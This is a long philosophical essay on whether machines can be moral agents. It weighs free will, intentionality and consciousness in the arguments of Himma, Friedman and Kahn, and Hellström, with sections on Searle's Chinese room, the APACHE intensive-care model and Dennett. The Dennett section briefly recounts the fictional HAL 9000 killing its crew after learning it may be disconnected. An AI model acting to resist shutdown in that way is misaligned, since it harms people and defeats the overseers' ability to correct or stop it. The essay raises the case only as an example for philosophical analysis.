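# Free will as a condition of moral agency in machines: Himma, Hellström, and Friedman and Kahn

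## What moral agency and free will mean, and how the three arguments came to be grouped

A moral agent is a being whose actions can be morally right or wrong and who, by most definitions, can be held responsible for them. The standard example is a normal human adult. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for more than thirty years over whether a robot, program or other manufactured system could be an artificial moral agent. A common argument against the possibility is that a moral agent needs free will and no machine has it. Free will here means roughly the control over one's choices needed to deserve praise or blame.

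In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), Behdadi and Munthe survey this debate and attribute the claim that moral agency needs free will to three works. These are Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn's *Human Agency and Responsible Computing* (1992), the philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009), and the computer scientist Thomas Hellström's *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* (2012).

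### Moral agency

Himma first defines an agent as anything that performs acts. People and dogs are agents in this sense, but a tree is not, because growing leaves is not an act. A moral agent is also accountable for its behaviour, which means that moral standards govern the behaviour and others may evaluate it by those standards.

Being a moral agent is different from being morally responsible for a particular thing, which means being a fitting target of praise or blame for it. The 2004 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who comes upon a car accident and does not even use her phone to call for help. She may well deserve blame. If her phone was dead, she probably doesn't, but she is a moral agent either way. The question of blame would not arise for a toddler at the same roadside. Causing harm is also different from being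 responsible for it. Young children cause outcomes without meeting the general requirements for responsibility, according to the current version of the entry. So the fact that a robot injured somebody doesn't establish whether it did wrong.

Being a moral agent is different from being a moral patient, a being whom others can wrong. In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Jen Semler (2025) describes agents as actors and patients as recipients. Infants, for example, are only recipients. The common view is that every moral agent is also a moral patient, but Semler sees no obvious reason why there could not be an agent that nobody can wrong. She leaves the question open, and Behdadi and Munthe also don't assume that the two are linked. An argument that machines cannot be moral agents therefore does not settle whether anyone can wrong them.

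Even with these distinctions, "moral agency" is ambiguous. Semler collects eight meanings that philosophers have given it, including having moral obligations, being open to praise and blame, acting competently in moral matters, and being autonomous. Free will is a far more plausible condition for some of these, such as deserving blame, than for others, such as moral competence.

### Free will

Philosophers usually divide free will into two components. The first is alternative possibilities, the ability to have chosen or acted otherwise. The second is source control, which means being the origin of one's action in a way that makes the action one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) illustrates source control with a person who picks up a cup of coffee. She is the source of that event, while her heartbeat merely happens to her. Many philosophers think that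 free will involves both components, though some think one is enough.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) reports that some philosophers use the term for the strongest kind of control that moral responsibility requires, whatever that turns out to be. Responsibility then requires free will by definition, but nothing follows about machines until someone specifies what that control consists of.

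The old dispute over determinism concerns what free will requires. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. In *Free Will*, a review of recent research, Waller (2019) borrows an illustration from the philosopher Eddy Nahmias and his colleagues. In it, a universe starts over again and again from the same initial conditions and under the same laws. Each time, a woman named Jill decides to steal a necklace at a particular moment, and then steals it. The question is whether she steals it of her own free will.

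Incompatibilists hold that nobody has free will if determinism is true, so they conclude that Jill lacks it. The best-known argument for their view is Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument. If determinism is true, Jill's theft is a consequence of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither is up to her, so the theft isn't either. Some incompatibilists emphasize her lack of alternatives, while others emphasize that the theft has its ultimate source in conditions that existed before she was born. Libertarians are incompatibilists who believe that people do have free will, and so that our world is not deterministic, as Jill's is, at the moments when we choose freely. Free will sceptics believe that nobody has free will.

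Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. On the simplest version, Jill took the necklace freely because she wanted to and nobody forced her to. If she had thought of how disappointed her family would be, she might have left it. Earlier compatibilists proposed that a person could have done otherwise if she would have done otherwise had she chosen to. This analysis fails for compulsions. Suppose Jill is a kleptomaniac who cannot even choose to leave a necklace alone. She would still have left it if she had chosen to, so the analysis implies that she could have left it, when she plainly lacked that ability.

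Many later theories of responsibility are based instead on reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. For example, an ordinary thief would put a necklace back if she saw a guard, but a severe kleptomaniac might not.

Some compatibilists go further and deny that responsibility requires alternative possibilities at all. They draw on an example Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. In a version adapted to the necklace, an accomplice wants Jill to steal it and can interfere with her deliberation if she wavers. She never wavers, so he does nothing. She could not have done otherwise, yet she seems responsible because she did it on her own. Critics ask how the accomplice can know in advance that she won't waver. If he relies on a sign that guarantees her choice, the story already assumes determinism, and incompatibilists will not grant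 that she is responsible. If nothing guarantees it, she may have had an alternative after all. The dispute continues, but the example did much to shift attention from what else a person might have done to what actually led her to act.

### The argument about machines

With the terms in place, the argument takes three lines:

1. Moral agency requires free will.
2. Machines lack free will.
3. So machines are not moral agents.

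The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise alone implies nothing about machines, and one can accept it while rejecting the second. Behdadi and Munthe cite James Moor as allowing that future machines might acquire free will, and Selmer Bringsjord as arguing that they never could. They also mention a 2006 paper in which Joseph Nadeau claims that only machines can be truly free. So an author who holds (1) does not necessarily hold (3).

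The strength of line (1) also depends on what "free will" means in it. If the term has its libertarian sense, line (2) is easy to argue for, at least for a program that always gives the same output from the same input and starting state. A source of genuine randomness would make the program indeterministic, though it is hard to see how that alone would give it any control. But on this reading (1) has an unwelcome consequence: if human choices turned out to be deterministic, no human being would be a moral agent either. A free will sceptic who accepts (1) must already conclude that no human being is a moral agent.

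Suppose instead that free will means reasons-responsiveness. More people can then accept (1), since it no longer depends on the physics of the brain. But (2) no longer follows from the fact that a machine runs a program. Somebody has to find out whether the machine recognises reasons and changes what it does when they change, and people will disagree about what counts as recognising a reason. The argument fails if it uses a modest sense of free will in (1) and a demanding one in (2).

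The usual argument for (1) starts from blame. To blame someone is to treat her harshly, with resentment or rebuke, and that seems unfair unless what she did was up to her. This supports a link between free will and deserving blame, but it supports (1) only if every moral agent is the kind of being who can deserve blame, which some writers on machines deny.

Philosophers have also proposed marks of a moral agent other than free will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* distinguishes three traditions: one appeals to free will as a special causal power, another to the capacity to act on reasons, and a third to moral feelings such as sympathy and shame. According to the same article, modern science has largely discredited the first, and almost all modern philosophers approach responsibility as compatibilists. This overstates the agreement, since Waller's review still treats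 libertarianism as a serious position, but it is a reason to doubt that (1) is common ground in any strong sense.

Writers on machines usually sort themselves by a different division. On what Behdadi and Munthe call the standard view, a moral agent must have rationality, free will or autonomy, and phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience, such as what it is like to feel pain. Deborah Johnson, who requires that an action come from the agent's own mental states, is their main example. The functionalist view requires only certain kinds of behaviour and response, whatever lies behind them. Its best-known defenders here are Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who ask only for interaction, independence and adaptability. What a defender of the standard view treats as a mere sign of the real thing, a functionalist treats as sufficient. ("Functionalism" is also the name of a theory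 of mind, and a functionalist about moral agency need not accept it.)

The word "autonomy" in the phrase "free will or autonomy" has a weaker meaning in engineering than in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes how, in computing, it tends to mean that a system can perform complex tasks in unpredictable surroundings for long periods without a human in the loop. Philosophers more often mean self-government, which is acting from thoughts and motives that are authentically one's own. A robot could be autonomous in the engineers' sense without anyone having shown that it governs itself.

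### How the survey groups the authors

The grouping of Himma, Hellström, and Friedman and Kahn comes from one sentence in Behdadi and Munthe's paper, at the start of its fifth section, on free will and autonomy. They report that several participants in the debate have claimed that free will is necessary for moral agency, and cite the three works. They then cite two more works for the claim that autonomy is necessary, which they call similar and perhaps related. They don't quote any of the three on free will there or compare them.

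Behdadi and Munthe then criticise this part of the debate as a whole. They say it uses the concept of free will without engaging with the main problems in the philosophical literature, such as the dispute between compatibilists and incompatibilists. Participants assume that human beings have free will, then ask whether a machine could have source control, that is, whether something people built for a purpose could be the origin of what it does. Behdadi and Munthe find one exception in Johnson, who ties morality and accountability to a non-deterministic and somewhat mysterious side of human behaviour. They read this as assuming libertarian free will, and point out that this assumption exposes the idea of human moral agents to the standard objections to libertarianism.

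The complaint is a good one because what could count as evidence for (2) depends on the omitted dispute. If compatibilists are right, a critic of machine agency cannot rely on the fact that programs run deterministically. The obstacle would have to be something else about machines, perhaps that somebody else designed them or that they lack beliefs and desires. But the complaint applies only to arguments that depend on free will, since other arguments don't need to address compatibilism.

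The grouping comes from Behdadi and Munthe's survey, and Himma, Hellström, and Friedman and Kahn do not all make the same argument. Behdadi and Munthe also list Friedman and Kahn among those who require phenomenal consciousness, and Himma and Hellström among those who require rationality. Semler instead cites Himma for the view that machines lack the mental states that moral agency needs, and Friedman and Kahn for the view that machines lack intentionality, the capacity of mental states to be about something.

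Himma best fits the description in Behdadi and Munthe's survey. They quote his definition of moral agency, which requires the capacities to make free choices, to deliberate about what one ought to do, and to understand and apply moral rules. His abstract introduces free choice as one of two capacities that people generally think necessary for moral agency, so he is partly reporting a common opinion.

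Hellström mentions free will only briefly and sets the underlying question aside. His argument is based on what he calls autonomous power, the amount and level of actions, interactions and decisions an agent can perform on its own. He particularly emphasizes the ability to learn.

Friedman and Kahn's argument is harder to classify. If Semler reads them correctly, it concerns intentionality, which a being can have without free will. The kleptomaniac has beliefs about the necklace and a desire for it, but she lacks control over whether she takes it.

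## A hospital computer that could end treatment: Friedman and Kahn on intentionality

Friedman and Kahn wrote *Human Agency and Responsible Computing* for people who build computer systems. It appeared in the *Journal of Systems and Software* in 1992, and Weckert reprinted it in *Computer Ethics* (2007). They observe that people mostly take an interest in responsible computing after a disaster, such as the Therac-25 radiation machine overdosing cancer patients. They wanted to do more than limit damage, so they asked what kind of thing can be morally responsible for an action. Their argument that computers cannot be morally responsible takes up about two of the article's eight pages, and the rest is mostly about design.

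### What a moral agent must have

Friedman and Kahn's opening example is a machine that gives drugs to patients in intensive care. The system is "closed-loop", meaning that it monitors the patient and adjusts the dose without a doctor or nurse in between. But it may give the wrong drug because it checks fewer variables than a doctor at the bedside would, or because its programmers did not foresee an unusual case. They ask whether the system itself could then be responsible, even in part.

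They approach this by comparing two cases in which a falling boulder kills a hiker. In the first, the ground under the boulder shifts, and in the second, a man pushes it. The man wants to kill the hiker, believes the push will send the boulder onto him, understands that a boulder that heavy will kill him and, in their words, "freely chose to perform the act". Both the ground and the man cause a death, but only the man is responsible for it. Friedman and Kahn attribute the difference to intentionality, which they define as at least the capacity for beliefs, desires, understandings, intentions and volition. Philosophers usually use the word in a weaker sense, to mean being about something, but the ground lacks intentionality in that sense too.

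John McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, had claimed that even a thermostat has beliefs about whether the room is too hot or too cold, and acts on them much as a person who feels hot takes off a sweater. Friedman and Kahn think this could be true only if human minds do less, or machines have more of a mind, than we suppose, and they reject both possibilities.

Friedman and Kahn argue against the deflating view of human beings, on which our beliefs and choices are epiphenomenal, meaning that they accompany our actions without causing them. They admit that nobody can refute this view conclusively, just as nobody can prove that she is not a brain in a vat, but that is no reason to believe it. If beliefs and desires had no effect on our actions, it would be hard to explain why our species has them, and we would have to give up the distinction between accidental and intended harm.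 Even someone who tries to show that desires have no effect seems to be acting on a desire to understand.

This is a reasonable reply to epiphenomenalism, but it doesn't address determinism. If determinism is true, the man's desire to kill still causes the push, and earlier events cause the desire.

### Searle's Chinese room

Friedman and Kahn rely on the philosopher John Searle to argue against the view that machines have minds like ours. They quote his thought experiment from a 1990 article in *Scientific American*. Searle imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols, which he cannot read, and a rule book in English that tells him how to match the symbols by shape alone. People outside hand in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to choose which symbols to hand back. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he understands no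 Chinese and could never learn any this way.

Searle is doing the computer's job here. The rule book is the program and the baskets are the database. The argument then runs:

1. A computer running a program manipulates symbols by their form alone (syntax).
2. Manipulating symbols by their form does not supply their meaning (semantics).
3. Beliefs, desires and other intentional states have meaning.
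4. So running a program does not give a computer intentional states.

The Chinese room example is meant to support step 2. If following the rules is not enough for Searle to understand Chinese, it should not be enough for a computer that follows the same rules.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates the narrow conclusion that a program can make a computer appear to understand language but not actually understand it from the broad conclusion that minds must result from biological processes. Friedman and Kahn need only the narrow one. They explicitly allow that something other than a brain might someday have a mind, and deny only that computers "as we can conceive of them today" have one. Their conclusion is less temporary than that phrase suggests. If Searle is right, future programs won't produce understanding either, because they will still be programs,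 and a machine could have a mind only if it worked in some other way.

The best-known objection is the systems reply. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, its defenders say that the story makes us look at the wrong agent, because perhaps the whole system understands Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do everything in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle's critics were not persuaded. Friedman and Kahn mention that 26 commentaries accompanied his original 1980 paper, and they think he has defended himself well, but they do not go through the objections. So the part of their case that concerns computers depends almost entirely on Searle.

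### Where free will comes in

Friedman and Kahn sum up their case in three propositions, which are that intentionality is necessary for moral agency, that human intentionality causes our actions, and that computers as we can now conceive of them cannot have intentionality. They don't mention free will in any of the three. The term appears only in their discussion of epiphenomenalism, where they list it with feelings, beliefs and understandings as things people think they have.

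Two other phrases come close. Friedman and Kahn say that the man "freely chose" to push the boulder, but they never explain the phrase or use it again. They also end their definition of intentionality with "volition". If intentionality is necessary for moral agency and includes volition, then volition is necessary too. But volition is ordinarily just the willing of an act, and a person can will an act without the control over her choices that would make her deserve blame.

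The boulder cases cannot show whether such control is also needed, because the man has everything on the list and the ground has nothing. A better test would be a case in which a hypnotist has given the man an irresistible urge to push the boulder. He wants to kill the hiker, believes the push will do it, and intends to push. If he is not responsible, responsibility must require something beyond belief, desire and intention, and free will is the obvious candidate. Friedman and Kahn don't discuss such a case. Since they call intentionality necessary but never say it is sufficient, they could accept either verdict.

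So Friedman and Kahn do not treat free will as a separate condition of moral agency. Behdadi and Munthe cite them for the claim that moral agency requires free will. This reading has some basis, because Friedman and Kahn evidently assume that normal human agents choose freely. But Semler describes their argument more accurately as one about intentionality.

### APACHE and the decision to end treatment

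The article's main example is APACHE, a computer model for use in intensive care. As Friedman and Kahn describe it, APACHE determines when to withdraw life support from a patient. In 1992 no hospital was yet using it clinically, but Friedman and Kahn consider two ways a hospital might.

In a closed loop, APACHE would calculate that treatment should end and then turn off the life support itself. To the staff and the family, the computer would look like a purposeful decision maker. The doctors and nurses could also distance themselves from the ending of a life, since none of them would have turned off the life support. Friedman and Kahn regard these as separate distortions, because people attribute agency to a machine that has none and also lose sight of their own.

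At least some of the researchers developing APACHE rejected this use. "Computer predictions should never dictate clinical decisions", they wrote, because such decisions often involve many factors other than physiological data. They wanted a consultation system, whose recommendations the doctor is free to ignore.

Friedman and Kahn ask the reader to imagine how the computer could come to control a decision that seems to be left to the doctor. As the system continues to perform well, the staff come to trust its recommendations and eventually follow them more or less automatically. By then even an experienced doctor finds it hard to object, because she would be challenging the whole medical community, which stands behind the system. The computer's predictions now determine what happens to the patient, even though nobody has connected the computer to the switch.

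Suppose that a patient in such a unit might have recovered, for a reason that the model has no variable for. The doctor notices the reason but says nothing and withdraws treatment, as APACHE recommends, and the patient dies. Formally the decision was hers, but she can say that she did what everyone in the unit does. The hospital can reply that she was free to refuse, and the developers can point out that they warned against this kind of use. If Friedman and Kahn are right, the computer cannot be responsible for the death, however tempting it is to say that it decided, because it lacks intentionality. Some of these people may be responsible, though Friedman and Kahn offer no way of dividing the blame among them.

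They also write that users may have a diminished *sense* of their own agency, which is different from having less agency. The doctor may feel that she had no control over the decision when she did. Pressure from colleagues might reduce her blame but would hardly remove it, since she could still have spoken up. Freedom to act is one of the usual conditions of responsibility, and this example raises a question about the doctor's freedom, since other grounds already exclude the computer from responsibility.

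Friedman and Kahn conjecture that the computer could slide from advising on treatment to controlling it, but they cite no hospital where this happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case outside medicine. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes, which had an automated defence system called Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 passengers. Two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but their captains did not dispute the cruiser's identification because they thought its sophisticated system gave the crew information they lacked. Like the doctor, the captains had the right answer but deferred to a more impressive system. The parallel is not exact, because they were also deferring to another crew.

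### The design advice

Friedman and Kahn conclude that designers should not build systems that reduce users to mechanical roles or that imitate a person.

To avoid the mechanical role, Friedman and Kahn recommend participatory design, in which future users help to shape a system from the start. Their example is a computerised record-keeping system that Thoresen developed with hospital nurses, who helped to decide which problems it should solve and how to put it into practice. Friedman and Kahn expect people who have done this to see themselves as responsible for how the system is used. That is plausible, but it may not prevent the slide they fear with APACHE, because doctors who had helped to build the model might trust it even more.

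Friedman and Kahn have the same worry about teaching software. GREATERP, a program that tutors beginners in the programming language LISP, interrupts a student who makes an "incorrect" entry and forces her back to its own solution, even if hers would have worked. This gives her little reason to see the learning as her own responsibility. They prefer software such as spreadsheets, where the student has to work out when the tool is useful and judge the result herself.

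The case against making computers imitate people rests on several observations of users. Joseph Weizenbaum reported that adults confided in his conversation program DOCTOR as if it were a person. Sherry Turkle interviewed children who accused Merlin, an electronic game that played tic-tac-toe, of cheating. When David Rumelhart and Donald Norman told beginners that a text editor was like a secretary, the beginners expected it to know whether they were typing text or a command.

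The most serious example is a simulated failure at a nuclear power plant. The operators had received instructions about the limits of the expert system that assisted them, but they still expected it to know, without being told, that the cooling system had failed.

Friedman and Kahn therefore favour interfaces in which it is clear that the user is the one acting. To delete a file, for example, she drags its icon onto a picture of a trash can, and nothing on the screen looks like an assistant who might have deleted it for her.

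Merlin is a difficult case for this advice, because the children accused it even though a tic-tac-toe game hardly imitates a person. People may attribute intentions to anything that responds to them. If so, a plain interface would help only somewhat. Friedman and Kahn acknowledge that little research had addressed the question directly, and call for interviews and observations of users. Friedman and Lynette Millett later studied whether people blame computers.

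Much of the advice would hold even if Searle were wrong, because doctors should keep thinking about when to end treatment whatever goes on inside the computer. The objection to human-like machines depends more on his argument. If a computer had beliefs and intentions, an interface that presented it as having them would not be misleading.

### Whether intentionality brings free will with it

If computers lack intentionality, it is hard to see how they could have free will. A choice is made between options, and a being without any states about anything has no options in mind. The problem arises on each of the main accounts of free will. A being cannot respond to a reason that it does not grasp at all, and its actions can hardly be its own if it has no desires or intentions for them to come from. Indeterminism would not help either, since a radioactive atom does not choose to decay even if nothing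 fixed the moment of its decay in advance.

So Friedman and Kahn could have added that computers have no free will. This would not have strengthened their case, because it would depend on their claim that computers have no intentionality. Anyone who thinks Searle is wrong about intentionality would reject both claims.

A being can have intentionality without having free will. Himma describes dogs as intentional beings that perform acts but cannot deliberate on reasons. A dog that takes a sausage from the table wants it and knows where it is, but few people think the dog deserves blame as a human thief does. The hypnotised man and the kleptomaniac have far richer beliefs and intentions than a dog, yet they still seem to lack the control that blame requires. So if a future computer acquired real beliefs and desires, it would meet Friedman and Kahn's condition, but this would not show that it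 had free will.

Reading "volition" as free will would avoid this result, because intentionality would then include free will by definition. Friedman and Kahn would need to argue that human beings have free will, but they argue only that our mental states cause our actions, which is also true of the dog and the hypnotised man.

### Dennett on HAL

HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills most of the crew after learning that they may disconnect it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett asks whether that would be murder in *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), which MIT Press republished as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020). Dennett does not mention Friedman and Kahn, but his account of what a computer could be directly challenges theirs.

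Dennett begins with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that won a game against the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1996. He calls it an intentional system, meaning that we can predict and explain its behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and rationality to it. He credits the win to Deep Blue itself, since its programmers did not find the winning moves. But he thinks full moral responsibility also requires higher-order intentionality, the capacity for beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires. In a 1996 draft of the essay, he cites his paper *Conditions of Personhood* (1976) for this condition. Deep Blue shows little sign of higher-order intentionality, because it cannot notice or criticise the policies that govern its own search. HAL does have this capacity, as when it remarks that it cannot get rid of a suspicion about the mission, which is a thought about one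 of its own thoughts.

Dennett thinks that someone could, in principle, build HAL. Writing all of HAL's knowledge by hand would take hundreds of person-centuries, so in practice a robot would have to learn by living among people for years, as researchers at MIT then hoped their robot Cog would. But he regards the body and the years of learning as only practical requirements. Once one machine had learned enough, its makers could copy the result as easily as a compact disc.

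Higher-order intentionality is still only a necessary condition. Dennett then discusses the excuses we accept from people, such as insanity, duress and brainwashing. Brainwashing excuses someone if she can no longer think for herself. He explains that thinking for oneself means being able to be "moved by reasons", which includes being open to persuasion and new evidence. This is reasons-responsiveness, so Dennett comes closer to stating a free will condition than Friedman and Kahn do, although he never uses the term in the essay. The hypnotised man fails his test because no argument or evidence could have stopped him.

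Friedman and Kahn could accept all of this as an account of what responsibility requires and still deny that a computer could meet it. They would say that Dennett has repeated McCarthy's mistake with a more advanced machine. Attributing beliefs to a thermostat can help us predict what it will do, but that doesn't show that it has any. They could also use the distinction, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, between real understanding and understanding that is merely "as-if". If Deep Blue's beliefs are only as-if, adding as-if beliefs about those beliefs does not make either layer real. Dennett does not seriously answer the Chinese room argument in his essay, and mentions it only to joke that Searle could never shuffle the symbols fast enough to keep up with HAL.

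Dennett could reply that he judges HAL by the same standard we apply to each other. We never observe another person's beliefs directly, but attribute them to her to make sense of what she does. Friedman and Kahn point out that human beings experience their own intentional states, but that gives each of us evidence about only one case. For everyone else we rely on behaviour and on the fact that other people are built much as we are. If HAL behaved like a person in every respect, Friedman and Kahn would have to base their denial on how it was built, and so again on Searle's claim that no program is enough. Both sides allow that something other than a brain might have a mind, so their main disagreement is over Searle's claim.

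They would agree about APACHE. It has no beliefs about its own predictions and cannot be persuaded. A doctor who thought it was wrong about a patient could enter different numbers, but could not give it a reason to reconsider.

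## A man drugged into rage: Himma on free choice and consciousness

Unlike Friedman and Kahn, Himma makes free will an explicit condition of moral agency. In the extended abstract of his 2009 paper, he writes that only an agent can be a moral agent "and, indeed, only a free agent". He supports this with one short example, about a drugged person, and then turns to consciousness, the paper's main subject. The example doesn't really illustrate the condition he attaches to it.

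### Agents and moral agents

Himma counts both dogs and people as agents, and he divides agents by how they came to exist. Natural agents exist because of biological processes. Artificial agents exist because other intentional agents manufactured them from existing materials external to the makers. The requirement that the materials be external presumably keeps children out of the artificial group, since parents can produce an agent on purpose but do so with their own bodies.

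Himma allows that a highly sophisticated computer, which is clearly artificial, might also be an agent. His definitions don't rule out a manufactured moral agent, though Johnson and others have argued that a designed machine could never be the true source of what it does.

Moral agency adds accountability, which Himma treats as equivalent to moral responsibility. In support, he quotes the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), which defines moral agents as those "expected to meet the demands of morality", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which defines a moral agent as someone to whom responsibility can be attributed.

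Himma calls these claims comparatively uncontroversial. But Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, points out that an agent might have moral duties without being open to praise and blame, and free will is a more plausible condition for blame than for duties.

### The four elements

Behdadi and Munthe quote the definition that Himma gives in the paper itself. Something is a moral agent if and only if it:

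1. is an agent,
2. can make free choices,
3. can deliberate about what it ought to do, and
4. can understand moral rules and apply them correctly in paradigm cases.

"If and only if" means that each element is necessary and the four together are enough. A machine that reasoned flawlessly about right and wrong would still not be a moral agent if it could not choose freely.

In the extended abstract, Himma lists only two capacities, free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. To know right from wrong, he says, a moral agent needs concepts such as "obligatory" and "permissible" and a grasp of basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people intentionally unless they have done something to warrant it. She must also notice which facts make a principle relevant, and so see that this one covers pointing a loaded gun at someone's head and pulling the trigger. And she must reach the right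 verdict in plain cases, such as that the rule governing murder prohibits setting fire to a person. Himma says this requirement is why we don't punish someone whose psychosis prevents her from understanding the moral character of what she does.

This standard is fairly low, since hardly anyone who understood the rules would get the plain cases wrong. A moral agent does not have to solve the dilemmas that divide philosophers.

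Himma says much less about free choice. He presents both capacities as the standard account of moral agency. That is a sensible way to begin a paper about consciousness, but it gives people who doubt the free will condition little reason to accept it.

The received account is also less settled than this suggests. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists free will only among "other suggested conditions", as part of having an enduring self and an inner life. The entry gives several interpretations of what it takes to meet the demands of morality. On the weakest, a being need only be able to obey some moral laws, such as the law against murder, even if purely from fear of punishment. On an intermediate interpretation, it must be able to do the right thing out of altruistic impulses. On the Kantian interpretation, it must be able to rise above its feelings and passions and act for the sake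 of the moral law. The weakest interpretation would count many beings that Himma excludes as moral agents, perhaps including a well-trained dog.

### The injection

In Himma's example, A injects B with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry. Himma concludes that B has not freely chosen his behaviour. Himma doesn't say what B does, but if B punched a bystander, almost everyone would say A was to blame.

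But this verdict is about one act, and Himma's definition concerns a general capacity. B has the capacity to choose freely, and the drug prevents him from using it for an hour or so. He is still a moral agent during that hour, just as a sleeping person is. To support the definition, we have to extend the example to someone who is always in B's condition, such as a woman whose every act comes from impulses she cannot resist. She understands moral rules and can work out that she is about to do something wrong, but her conclusions never affect what she does. Himma's definition implies that she is not a moral agent, which seems right if moral agency means accountability.

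It is harder to say what B lacks. Himma proposes that to choose one's behaviour freely, one must at least be its direct cause. This condition works well for a different case, in which A seizes B's arm and swings it into the bystander. There, A is the direct cause of the blow, and B's beliefs and desires play no part in it.

In the drug case, by contrast, A injects B with a drug that makes him angry, and the anger moves him to throw the punch. The anger is B's own, and A's injection is only an indirect cause of the punch. So on the most natural reading of "direct cause", B meets the minimum, and something else must explain his lack of freedom.

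Himma describes B as helpless to resist, and this is probably why B doesn't seem to have chosen freely. Changing the dose shows that this helplessness matters more than the sequence of causes. Suppose that a weaker injection makes B only as angry as an ordinary insult would, and that he could still calm down or leave the room. A's injection still causes the anger, and the anger still causes the punch. But B now seems to have chosen to hit the bystander, because he could have resisted, even if the drug is some excuse.

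A's involvement is not essential either. If a brain tumour had caused the same irresistible anger, B would be no more to blame than he is after the injection. Some philosophers think that interference by another person makes a special difference. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) takes this position, and if its argument extends to injections, B may not even be acting intentionally when he throws the punch. But this would not explain why he is also blameless when the cause is a tumour.

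Someone could defend Himma's minimum by identifying B with only his considered judgement and settled values. The anger would then not be part of B, so something other than B would cause the punch. This resembles the "deep self" views Semler describes in her thesis, on which people are responsible for actions that reflect who they really are. But "direct cause" would no longer explain much by itself, because the verdict would depend on a theory of which mental states are truly one's own, and Himma's abstract does not offer one. The weaker dose is also a problem for this defence, because the anger is just as foreign to B there, yet he seems to choose.

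Addiction raises the same issue in real life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, many theorists deny that the drug-directed actions of people with addictions are up to them. When an addict walks to a dealer to buy heroin, her own craving is the only direct cause, so if she is not responsible, it must be because she cannot resist the craving. How far addicts can resist is partly an empirical question.

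Machines easily meet the direct-cause condition. A robot vacuum cleaner that turns away from a wall causes its own movement in a way that a remote-controlled toy car does not. Himma offers direct causation only as a minimum, so he doesn't have to call the vacuum cleaner free. But the condition can't distinguish people from machines.

It is less clear what it would take for a machine to resist something. A person who resists has an impulse to act, judges that they shouldn't, and holds back because of that judgement. Suppose that one component of a delivery robot pushes obstacles aside, and another stops the push if the obstacle is a person. If somebody disabled the second component, the robot would resemble B in one respect. But it might have nothing that deserves to be called an impulse or a judgement, and Friedman and Kahn would say that it has neither.

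### Whether free choice requires indeterminism

Direct causation is compatible with determinism. If determinism is true, events before B's birth are among the causes of everything he does, but not the direct ones. Indeterminism could make the condition harder to meet, because an uncaused event has no direct cause.

The phrase "able to resist" is ambiguous. Many compatibilists hold that an angry person can resist if a good enough reason would have stopped her, such as noticing that the bystander was holding a baby. No reason would have stopped B, so he differs from an ordinary angry person even if determinism is true.

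For an incompatibilist, a person can resist only if she might have held back given exactly the same past and laws of nature. If determinism is true, nobody can resist in this sense, so the drug deprives B of no ability he would otherwise have had. An incompatibilist can accept this and say that determinism would put all of us in B's position. But Himma presents B's condition as abnormal, and most people accept his verdict without first asking whether the laws of physics are deterministic. The example therefore fits better with compatibilism.

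The example of the drugged man does not show that Himma is a compatibilist. His abstract mentions neither determinism nor compatibilism, so it is open to Behdadi and Munthe's complaint about the debate.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma for anyone who wants a stronger kind of freedom. On this view, the self can change its character to some degree after reflection, and is accountable only to the extent that it has this power. Critics object that either factors outside the agent's control determine her character, or a break in the causal chain makes her act random, and that she is not free in either case. Kantians reply that the objection is weaker than it looks.

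An engineer who wanted to build free choice into a machine would therefore need to know which kind to aim for. If free choice is sensitivity to reasons, she could try to build a system whose checks override its impulses, then test which reasons change what it does. But if it requires a break in the causal chain, the critics' objection applies to her machine as much as to a person.

### From accountability to consciousness

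Himma's conclusion about machines depends on consciousness. Himma grants that his conditions for moral agency do not explicitly mention it, but he thinks that each of them presupposes it. The argument in his abstract starts from accountability:

1. A moral agent is accountable for its behaviour.
2. Holding a being accountable involves praising, rewarding, censuring or punishing it.
3. These responses are rational only towards a being that can have conscious states such as pride and shame.
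4. So only a conscious being can be a moral agent.

If this is right, a machine could be a moral agent only if it could be conscious. Behdadi and Munthe report that Himma thinks machines could be conscious if they were sophisticated enough and sufficiently similar to paradigmatic human beings. So he accepts that moral agency requires free will but leaves open whether a machine could be a moral agent. Consciousness would not be enough, however, because a robot that could feel shame but could not resist any of its impulses would be like the woman who never acts on her own conclusions.

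Behdadi and Munthe also list Himma among writers who hold that consciousness may be necessary for moral responsibility but not for moral agency. This doesn't fit his abstract, where he says that accountability is central to the meaning of "moral agency", so if accountability requires consciousness, moral agency does too.

Step 3 is most plausible for punishment, because there seems to be little point in locking up a robot that cannot mind it. But people can deserve a response that has no effect on them. It isn't irrational to praise the dead for their courage, although they can no longer feel proud. Himma could answer that the dead were at least capable of pride when they acted. He would have more difficulty with other ways of holding someone accountable, such as demanding an explanation or compensation, which can have a point whether or not the wrongdoer feels anything.

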